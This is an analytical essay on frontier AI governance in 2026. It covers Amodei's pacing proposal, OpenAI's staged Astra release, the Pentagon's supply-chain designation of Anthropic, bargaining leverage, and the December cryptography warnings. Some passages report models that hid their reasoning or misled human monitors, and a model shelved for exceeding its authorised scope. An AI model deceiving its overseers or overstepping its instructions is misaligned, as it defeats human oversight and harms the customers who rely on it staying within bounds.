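The first step in Amodei's plan is for developers to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether a company is keeping its safety promises. Anthropic committed to that step alone, but the step doesn't provide any extra time by itself. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, which needs government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The third is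 coordination between governments, including authoritarian ones.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Sam Altman agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier", and OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown. The companies had thus agreed on the step that requires the least sacrifice from them, while the steps that would provide more time still depended on governments. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, so American restraint might shrink the American lead less than it seems.

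In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admits that being ahead helps Anthropic pull others towards safer practices but also speeds up the field. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic sometimes makes such sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. He also reports that the companies haven't given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

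### What OpenAI did with Astra

OpenAI had to make the same choice with GPT-6 Astra. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach the Critical level for cyber capabilities under its own safety framework. Two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were due to get access within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to use a programme called Daybreak to widen access to the model and loosen its cyber safeguards.

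This staged release combined two of the options in the first table. Ordinary customers could soon buy access to most of the model's capabilities, but OpenAI limited who could use its full hacking skills. This makes commercial sense when the danger lies in one domain, because a company can withhold one skill and still sell the rest.

The same approach couldn't save the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI shelved it because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Filters that stop criminals from asking for exploits are of limited help when a model oversteps the instructions of honest customers. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI acknowledged the delay on November 18 and said it had temporarily stopped training some systems. However, AISI had tested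 a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by December 1, so OpenAI had kept developing stronger models during the delay.

OpenAI gave up sales for safety in this case, which counts against the simplest version of the race model. But it seems to have done so because of how its models behaved, and there is no sign that a large lead made it feel free to wait.

On November 24, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether the companies could safely release some of their unreleased models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous…* relays their accounts of models that hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, and that were difficult and at times impossible to control in tests. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased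 AI models* adds that some insiders thought the problem fixable, while others wanted training to stop. The companies were reportedly considering internal use, limited access and ending further training, but had made no formal decision.

OpenAI told Axios that it had new safety requirements that could delay releases, and Anthropic said that for safety it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Business Today reported that Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security. Some employees still feared that executives would put profits first. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that the largest companies agree in advance on a level of capability beyond which further progress would need extra safety guarantees, but no binding agreement existed.

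### Is the danger also an advertisement?

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, is among those who argue that developers' warnings also serve as marketing. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also calling it extremely powerful. Restricting access makes the model scarce and, as with Project Glasswing, introduces it to large companies that may later become customers. Anthropic or OpenAI could also afford to comply with strict rules more easily than a small competitor could.

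The timing of Amodei's call for a slowdown gives sceptics some grounds for doubt. Anthropic had already confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes, and Alberto lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the common readings of the essay. Some of the claims were also inflated, such as Claude's severity ratings for flaws in open-source software.

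The warnings about Mythos Preview may well have been good publicity, but they described a real ability to develop exploits. The strongest evidence comes from outside tests by AISI and Epoch AI, which don't sell Claude. Both found the model well above the trend in hacking.

Holding a model back also costs money, which makes it better evidence than an essay. The evidence is still imperfect, because a company short of computing power might lose little by serving fewer customers, and Amodei gives no dollar figure for the revenue he says Anthropic sacrificed. OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as an advertisement, since few businesses want to buy a model that goes beyond its instructions.

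The employees who spoke to Axios are also evidence against the marketing theory, because some of them wanted their own companies to stop training. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price for the first time in premarket trading that day, so if the warnings were meant to raise the share price, they weren't doing so that morning. The fall may have been unrelated to the story, since one congressman's comments mentioned major news from the chipmaker Nvidia the day before, which could have moved AI shares.

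Outsiders could check the claims about Mythos within weeks because Anthropic gave AISI and its partners access. Inc. Russia points out that no one can yet independently assess the unreleased models in the Axios story, because the companies keep the models' characteristics secret.

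## What gives a developer or a government the upper hand

A government that wants to use a private company's model has to accept the company's terms, negotiate better ones or compel the company by law. Its choice depends partly on leverage, the ability to win concessions because the other side would lose more without an agreement.

The developer has the model, the staff who understand it and the computing capacity to run it. It can also refuse customers who reject its terms. The government makes the law and can be a very large customer. It has intelligence on foreign hackers that no company could collect, and classified networks where it can test a model against real defences. It can also punish a company that refuses it.

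A developer loses some power once it hands over a model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the copies of Claude that run on Pentagon systems, or see what users ask them. The court described the company's limits on military use as purely contractual. Anthropic can still refuse to supply the next model.

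### A simple bargaining account

Suppose the leading model is worth 100 to a government, the next best is worth 40, and switching would cost 10 in retraining, new software and security checks. (These values are invented.) After switching, the government would have 30, so it would rather accept terms that cost it up to 70 than change supplier. The limit on the developer's leverage is

value of its model − value of the next best + cost of switching.

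If the next best model is worth 95, the limit falls to 15. The developer usually gets less than the limit, because it also loses something if the talks fail.

How much a model is worth to a government depends on the task. To an intelligence agency that looks for software flaws, a model with a large lead in hacking may be worth 100 and the next-best model 40. To an office that summarises documents, the same two models may be worth 100 and 95. A lead in one domain therefore gives a developer leverage over the agencies that need that skill, but little over the rest.

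The government's leverage likewise depends on what the developer would lose by refusing. Suppose a contract is worth 20 to the developer, and the government demands a change in the terms that the developer would pay 50 to avoid. The developer will refuse and give up the contract. If the government also threatens a penalty of 40, the developer would lose 60 by refusing, so it will give in. But if the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a court will overturn the penalty, its expected loss from refusing is only 40, and it will still refuse.

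However, a larger lead also gives the government a stronger reason to take control of the model. Doing so would have serious drawbacks, since the company might sue, its best engineers might leave, and other companies might stop selling to the government. If the government's total loss from taking control were 50, it would take control rather than accept terms that left it more than 50 worse off.

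| Value of the next best model | Most the government would concede if it could only switch | Most it would concede if it could also take control at a cost of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 15 | 15 |
| 80 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 70 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 |

The cost of taking control may also fall as the lead grows, because judges, legislators and voters may accept harsher measures against a more dangerous technology. If the cost fell to 20 by the time the next best model was worth only 40, the developer could obtain at most 20, less than the 30 it could have obtained with a smaller lead, when the next best model was worth 80.

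### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

When the dispute began, Anthropic already had a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. It was also the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

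On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview that same day, so the company's lead in hacking was probably larger than Hegseth realised.

He gave the executives three days to accept. If they refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage defence systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats imply opposite views of the capability gap. Excluding Claude makes sense if another company's model is nearly as good, but forcing Anthropic to supply it makes sense only if no other model will do.

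Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3, under two laws. By then OpenAI had announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

Events partly fit the bargaining account. The Pentagon had another supplier, and Anthropic could not make it accept the two restrictions. But switching took time. The Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, and it used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The day after the designation, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was still discussing contract language with Amodei and wrote, "I think we are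 very close here".

The government's penalties did not make Anthropic give in either. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the company presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Yet Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November. That is about four hundred times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement. A small supplier with few other customers would have found it much harder to refuse.

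Bargaining alone does not easily explain OpenAI's terms. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon seems to have accepted limits from OpenAI much like those it punished Anthropic for. OpenAI's wording may leave the military more freedom, and Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in its deal was "safety theater". The government may also have wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public. A simple bargaining account leaves out this motive, though a punishment that also hurts the government can still benefit it by making other suppliers more obedient.

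### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled on the designation made under Section 3252, a military procurement law that covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She found no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. She concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of a critic, which violated the company's right to free speech, and that it should have given Anthropic a hearing before designating it. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

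In September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that a developer manipulates its model by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the developer's motive.

MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon reasonably worried that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in her dissent that contractors would now face a choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

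The judges also saw the facts differently. The Washington majority relied partly on occasions when Claude had refused government requests. Lin examined one incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that the government's lawyers had cited repeatedly. The agency had been using the commercial version of Claude rather than the government one, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to solve the problem.

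Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had also abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version after delivery. The evidence that Anthropic would disable a weapon in use is therefore very weak. The majority's case is stronger for future models, because the developer decides in training what a model should refuse. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, but tests may not reveal everything it would refuse.

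Both rulings stood in late November. The California ruling did not affect the designation under the 2018 law, so contractors still had to keep Claude out of their defence work, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* explains.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company's argument that the majority's reading of the law "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The administration replied on November 18 that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court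 would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

If the Washington ruling stands, every American supplier will take the government's threats more seriously. In the earlier example, a developer that no longer expects a court to overturn the penalty would lose the full 60 by refusing, so it gives in.

### Agencies that wanted Mythos anyway

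When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, agencies that had just dropped its products became interested again. The Treasury had announced in March that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products, but by mid-April it was seeking Mythos to find flaws in its own software, according to *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

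On April 14, Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer at the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), told Cabinet departments by email that OMB was setting up protections so that agencies could begin using the model. He did not promise them access or a date. Three days later, Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, NASA and the NSA had begun deploying Mythos around that time.

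A court order in March had blocked the government-wide ban, so civilian agencies could legally use Anthropic's products again. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, whose designation under the 2018 law was still in force. In May, Michael defended treating Mythos differently by calling it "a separate national security moment", because it is good at finding and patching flaws.

The agencies' renewed interest is good evidence that a lead in a single domain creates leverage, since Anthropic had not changed its terms. But the company did not get the designation lifted. One reason may be that such leads are short, which limits their use in a legal dispute that lasts most of a year. GPT-5.5 followed Mythos within weeks, and Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки* reports Amodei's November 30 estimate that the leading American developers are only a few months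 apart.

Around the beginning of May, White House officials also opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, citing security concerns, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Futurism. One source added that the extra users would take up computing capacity and hamper the government's own use of the model, which Anthropic denied. If the source was right, the government was competing with other defenders for computing capacity that Anthropic controlled, which gave Anthropic some leverage. Anthropic nonetheless added about 150 organisations in June.

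The government itself caused some of the delay in getting Mythos to agencies. On June 10, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agency technology leaders had no clear direction from the White House on how to obtain and use the model. CISA, which helps civilian agencies defend their networks, got full access to Mythos Preview at about that time, two months after Anthropic's first private partners. A week later, it was still waiting for clear guidance, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

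Later in June, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). L'AntiDiplomatico's *La NSA perde l'accesso a uno strumento chiave di IA* relays a New York Times report that the agency had been using the model to find software flaws and lost access after the administration imposed export restrictions on Anthropic. The June directive was about foreign users, but it also deprived an American intelligence agency of one of its best tools. A government that coerces a developer can therefore lose some of a model's value even when the company obeys.

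The opposing effect in the bargaining account also has some support. The White House objection and the June directive both followed the Mythos announcement, and both concerned who could use Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic's warnings also gave its opponents an argument. A Trump-aligned think tank cited the company's statements about the threats that frontier models pose when it urged the Washington court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). But Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act six weeks before the Mythos announcement, so the size of the lead in hacking cannot fully explain the government's pressure on the company.

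### How well the government can judge for itself

A government that cannot measure models may concede too much or too little. Suppose its current model is worth 100 and switching to another would lose it 10. If officials believe the next best model is worth 40 when it is really worth 95, they may accept terms that leave them with 30, though switching would have left them with 85. If they believe it is worth 95 when it is really worth 40, they may reject terms that would have left them with 70 and switch, which leaves them with 30.

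The main civilian body for making such judgements is CAISSI, formerly CAISI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Anthropic offered ten times the centre's annual budget in credits for Project Glasswing. In April, the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

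UK AISI kept publishing its test results, and those from April for Mythos and GPT-5.5 showed any government that the next best model was close behind on one test. AISI also depends on developers for access to their models, but its money and permanent staff help it use that access.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but Michael has a conflict of interest in the Anthropic case. He is a member of the president's new Super Intelligence Force and one of the company's main opponents, and a report that Claude was safer or better than its rivals would weaken his position.

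CAISI is weak, but other parts of the government have their own ways to learn what models can do. The NSA has its own experts and benchmark, and the intelligence agencies have tried Mythos on classified networks, which tests the model more realistically than any simulation. Secret results can help officials negotiate, but Congress and the public cannot use them to judge whether the officials got a good deal.

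### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The case for the government rests largely on democratic accountability, because voters can remove a president but not a company's executives. Commanders also need to know in advance what a tool will do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticises Lin's decision for underrating the uncertainty when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Michael says Anthropic suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its restrictions. A commander would understandably not want to depend on that call.

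The record does not fully support some of the government's complaints. In November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. But Lin's order, which draws on both sides' documents, lists only the two restrictions the company refused to drop. Michael may have been thinking of Anthropic's standard terms.

The case for the supplier starts with its knowledge of the product. Anthropic had tested Claude and believed it was not safe for either of the prohibited uses. Companies can normally decline a sale, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A promise to obey the law also gives little protection where the law is out of date, as Anthropic says it is on AI surveillance. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the company's request for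 a rehearing. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports their claim that the company's position strengthens the American lead in AI.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Whether a refusal works as a veto depends on the capability gap. The government can easily switch suppliers if the next best model is nearly as good, but if that model is far behind, the supplier comes close to deciding what the military can do. The argument for government control becomes stronger as the lead grows. That argument does not justify punishing a supplier that is easy to replace. If the Pentagon had as many other vendors as Hegseth said, it could have bought from one of them.

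Congress could settle part of the disagreement by writing limits on military AI into law. Elected representatives would then set the limits for every supplier. OpenAI supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses and says companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone".

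## What a developer tells a government when only the developer knows

The developer usually learns first what a new model can do, and then chooses whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. Congress cannot set limits on a capability it doesn't know about, and officials who are told may be unable to check the claim. Any public warning reaches attackers as well as defenders.

A developer may exaggerate a danger to attract attention, or play it down to avoid restrictions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials think 10 in 100 new models are dangerous. The developer warns them about all 10, but also about 18 of the 90 harmless ones, out of caution or for publicity. A model that the developer warns about then has a 10 in 28 chance of being dangerous, or 36 per cent. If the government tests that model with a test that catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent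 of harmless ones, a positive result raises the chance to 91 per cent. But the government can run the test only if the developer gives it access.

A developer's silence can also mislead officials. If the developer keeps quiet about five of the ten dangerous models, a model without a warning still has about a 6.5 per cent chance of being dangerous. Officials who respond to every warning with new restrictions give developers a reason to keep quiet more often.

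### The spring briefings on Mythos

Before the limited release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic briefed senior officials across the US government on its uses in attack and defence, according to a company official cited in The Straits Times. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time. The dispute gave officials some reason to distrust the company and gave the company some reason to want to impress them.

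On April 7, the day of the public announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered Wall Street leaders in Washington and urged them to use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their banks' systems. The timing suggests that at least some financial officials knew about the announcement beforehand. But only banks with access to the model could follow the advice, and Anthropic decided which banks got access. JPMorganChase was already a launch partner in Project Glasswing. A small regional bank probably learned of the danger from the news and could not use the model to check its systems.

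Information also seems to have spread unevenly within the government. A week after the announcement, the White House budget office emailed Cabinet departments, promising only more information "in the coming weeks" and mentioning a possible "modified version" of the model. Neither Anthropic nor the government would say whether any agency already had access. CISA got full access only in June.

Officials who are briefed on a model but have no access to it can repeat a warning but cannot test it. According to The Straits Times, one person familiar with the matter described profound uncertainty among national defence officials about how to evaluate the risk. The same person compared giving Mythos to a lone hacker with turning an ordinary soldier into a special forces operator. A bank could not use that comparison to decide which of its machines to repair first. Britain was in a better position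 than most governments because UK AISI tested the model itself in April.

Anthropic's openness brought it government customers but also caused it trouble. White House officials soon objected to its plan to give more organisations access, and the June export directive followed. Another developer might conclude that telling officials less would leave it with more freedom. That would be risky, because officials who first learned of such a model from a leak or an attack might well react more harshly.

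### Two cryptography results in one week

The cryptography findings of December 2026 are easy to confuse with a different result, also about public-key cryptography, that Anthropic had published two days before the government's warning. A large enough quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to speed up certain calculations, could break most public-key methods now in use, including RSA. Nobody has built one that large, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued post-quantum standards, which rely on problems that should be hard for quantum computers too.

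Several of those standards use lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is easy in two dimensions but, as far as anyone knows, impractical in hundreds. Structured lattices have a repeating pattern that keeps the keys short, but an attacker might be able to exploit the pattern.

On November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on structured lattices that unreleased Claude models had found. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the company first showed the result to the government and to a group of outside cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group. Anthropic wrote that the work lowered "long-term confidence in structured lattices" but had no practical consequences for today's systems. Independent cryptographers also thought the attack was impractical.

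The government's warning on December 2 concerned findings separate from Anthropic's research. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, said the two were "not in the same ballpark" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

| | Lattice result | Findings behind the December 2 warning |
|---|---|---|
| Who found it | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
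| What it concerns | Post-quantum cryptography | Some cryptography in use today |
| Method | Published | Secret |
| Who has assessed it in public | Independent cryptographers | The American and British governments |
| Their view | No practical effect for now | No "immediate and widespread threat" |

On Monday, Anthropic gave people a reason to worry about the new standards, and on Wednesday the government told them to adopt those standards quickly. The advice still made sense, because the lattice attack needs a quantum computer that does not exist.

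### What officials said, and what they left out

The NSA wrote on its website that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptographic systems in use. It added that these discoveries, together with quantum computing, presented a "significant threat", according to Arab News. In a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA wrote that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

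The two statements are compatible, since a threat can be significant without being immediate. They also had different audiences, as the NSA was telling the operators and suppliers of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, while the joint statement was meant for everyone. But read literally, denying that a threat is "immediate and widespread" still allows for one that is immediate for a few targets, or one that will become widespread later. Whitehouse was clearer when he said he saw no immediate danger.

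In its guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several cryptographic methods it has not approved for government use, including some that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. It did not claim that anyone had broken them. For systems that cannot yet switch, it suggested larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that operators should isolate and monitor any system they cannot fix immediately.

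Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined Anthropic and OpenAI in backing the move to NIST's standards. Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026) reports that these six companies had been briefed and wanted more detail from the government. So they were asking their customers to act on something they did not fully know themselves. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal."

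Investors had to guess what this meant. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while cybersecurity shares soared. Cryptocurrency owners authorise payments with digital signatures, so anyone who could forge one could spend someone else's coins. Rumours also spread that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a 55-year-old problem about whether every puzzle with easily checked answers can also be solved easily. Some solutions to it could have made many kinds of encryption unsafe. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too advised companies to switch quickly.

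On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI tried to calm things down with a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They confirmed that both companies had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. An unnamed US official told Caputo and colleagues that "bank accounts are not being drained".

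The companies did not name the algorithms, explain their methods, give exact dates for their discoveries or say whether they had found the same weaknesses. Two sources told the Financial Times that RSA with 2,048-bit keys, a very common version, is not broken, according to *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026). The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda suspects a weakness in 256-bit elliptic curves, which do a similar job to RSA with much shorter keys. No official has confirmed this, though it would fit the claim about RSA.

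Cornelißen also relays reports that, before the public warning, the NSA had asked both companies to pause their research on cryptography and leave any further work to a small, separate team that coordinated closely with the agency. The NSA had reportedly been using AI for months to test cryptographic standards itself, and kept the results secret. If so, it was much better placed to judge the companies' claims than the officials Anthropic had briefed about Mythos. A specialist can also check a mathematical argument without running the model that produced it.

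On December 5, the two companies wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help develop new attacks on common cryptography. They did not mention a pause. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which may have been a polite way of disagreeing with the NSA.

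### When the state finds the flaw

The United States already has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal a security flaw, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but its designers intended it for flaws the government itself discovers. The White House published its charter in 2017. An agency that learns of a new, publicly unknown flaw submits it to a board of officials from the intelligence agencies and departments such as the Treasury, State, Commerce and Homeland Security. The NSA runs the board's secretariat. The board weighs how many people use the product and how much harm an attacker could do against the flaw's value for spying, military operations or police work. It also considers the effects on American companies and foreign relations. If the board votes for disclosure, an agency tells the product's maker; otherwise the flaw stays secret and the board reviews that decision every year.

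The process has never covered everything. In 2016, the FBI paid an outside party to unlock the iPhone of a gunman in San Bernardino, California. The bureau had not bought the technical details, so it said it had nothing to submit.

A company that finds a flaw can skip the board and tell the software's maker directly, as Anthropic did with many Mythos findings, even if the repair deprives the government of a spying tool. Mythos also found thousands of flaws, too many for officials to debate each one. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023.

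If a company tells the government first, the state gets an early look at a flaw it did not have to find, which it did not get under the old arrangement. In the cryptography case, the companies say they consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", but they do not say which interests the two sides weighed or who had the final say. Without the discovery dates, outsiders cannot tell how long the NSA knew before it warned anyone. The agency collects foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so it had a possible reason to wait, though there is no evidence that it waited.

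Also, no single company can repair a mathematical weakness in an algorithm. Thousands of companies build the same algorithm into their products and all of them have to replace it, so telling them all amounts to telling the public.

In an older case, IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis in 1974 while designing the cipher that became the American Data Encryption Standard. The technique attacks ciphers by studying how small changes to a message alter the scrambled result. The researchers made their own cipher resistant to it and, after talking to the NSA, kept it secret. Two academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published the technique around 1990, and the IBM cryptographer Don Coppersmith confirmed the story in 1994. The secrecy protected users of the American standard for about 16 years, but designers elsewhere, unaware of the technique, kept producing ciphers that it could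 break.

### Keeping the method secret while announcing the danger

In December 2026, the government and the companies announced that weaknesses existed and told people what to do, but did not explain how the weaknesses worked. Keeping those details secret is much harder with software, because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch. But the post-quantum standards already existed for another reason, so an attacker learns very little from their adoption. Attackers may learn more from the NSA's list of methods to remove, though all of them were already unapproved for national security systems.

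Complete silence would have been costly because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them years later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this. Suppose data must stay secret for S years, moving to new encryption takes M years, and a practical attack is A years away. The last message sent under the old system is then readable during the final

S + M − A years

of the period in which it should be secret. Take a foreign ministry whose cables must stay secret for ten years, with an attack six years away. If the ministry needs four years to switch, its last old-style cable is exposed for eight years. If it switches in one year, the figure is five, and far fewer cables are at risk. Neither choice helps with cables that spies have already recorded.

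Publishing everything would let outsiders check the findings and might persuade slow organisations to act. Publication let cryptographers establish within days that the lattice result was no emergency. But it would give attackers the method while most systems still use the old cryptography, and switching takes far longer than installing a patch. Withholding the method for now seems right, as long as organisations use the time to switch.

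How much time they have depends on how soon somebody else finds or steals the method. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report that puts security at leading AI developers at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation. Reuters could not verify the report. The table uses two invented rates, a 2 or 5 per cent risk of theft or rediscovery each month, to show the chance that the method is still secret at each of three deadlines.

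| Deadline for switching | Months from December 2026 | At 2% a month | At 5% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems, mid-2027 | 7 | 87% | 70% |
| Cloudflare, end of 2027 | 13 | 77% | 51% |
| High-risk systems in the European Union, end of 2030 | 49 | 37% | 8% |

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch several years later, and Cloudflare had planned to finish in 2029. A June executive order gives US agencies until 2030 to switch the keys of their most important systems, until 2031 for digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish everything else. The companies that know most about the weaknesses have given themselves much less time than the order gave agencies, which may be the best public evidence of how seriously they take their own findings.

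### Governments that hear later

Martin reports that the NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse confirmed that it was "new" and "valid", which made the American warning more believable. But he would not name the algorithms, and he said that questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA". British testers had used Mythos themselves and published their own results. This time, Britain could vouch for the finding but was apparently not free to decide what to tell its public.

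The British government told people there was "no imminent risk" to everyday encryption and to keep their devices up to date. A European Commission spokesman said the EU shared the NSA's concerns and had agreed a plan with member states to protect high-risk systems by the end of 2030, but he did not announce an earlier date.

A government outside the American intelligence partnerships has to take much more on trust. It does not know whether the NSA can already use the weaknesses against its messages, and it has reason to distrust the agency. In 2014, NIST withdrew its recommendation of a method for generating random numbers after reports that the NSA had deliberately weakened it. Such a government can still have its own experts study the new standards, which are public, and it needs protection against quantum computers regardless of what the companies found.

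## Government review of models before release in the United States

No federal law required Anthropic to show Mythos Preview to the American government before announcing it. On June 2, 2026, eight weeks after the announcement, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government test their most capable models early. Much of the argument since then has been over whether a developer could refuse.

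### What the order says

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director first consults other officials, including the head of CISA and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House.

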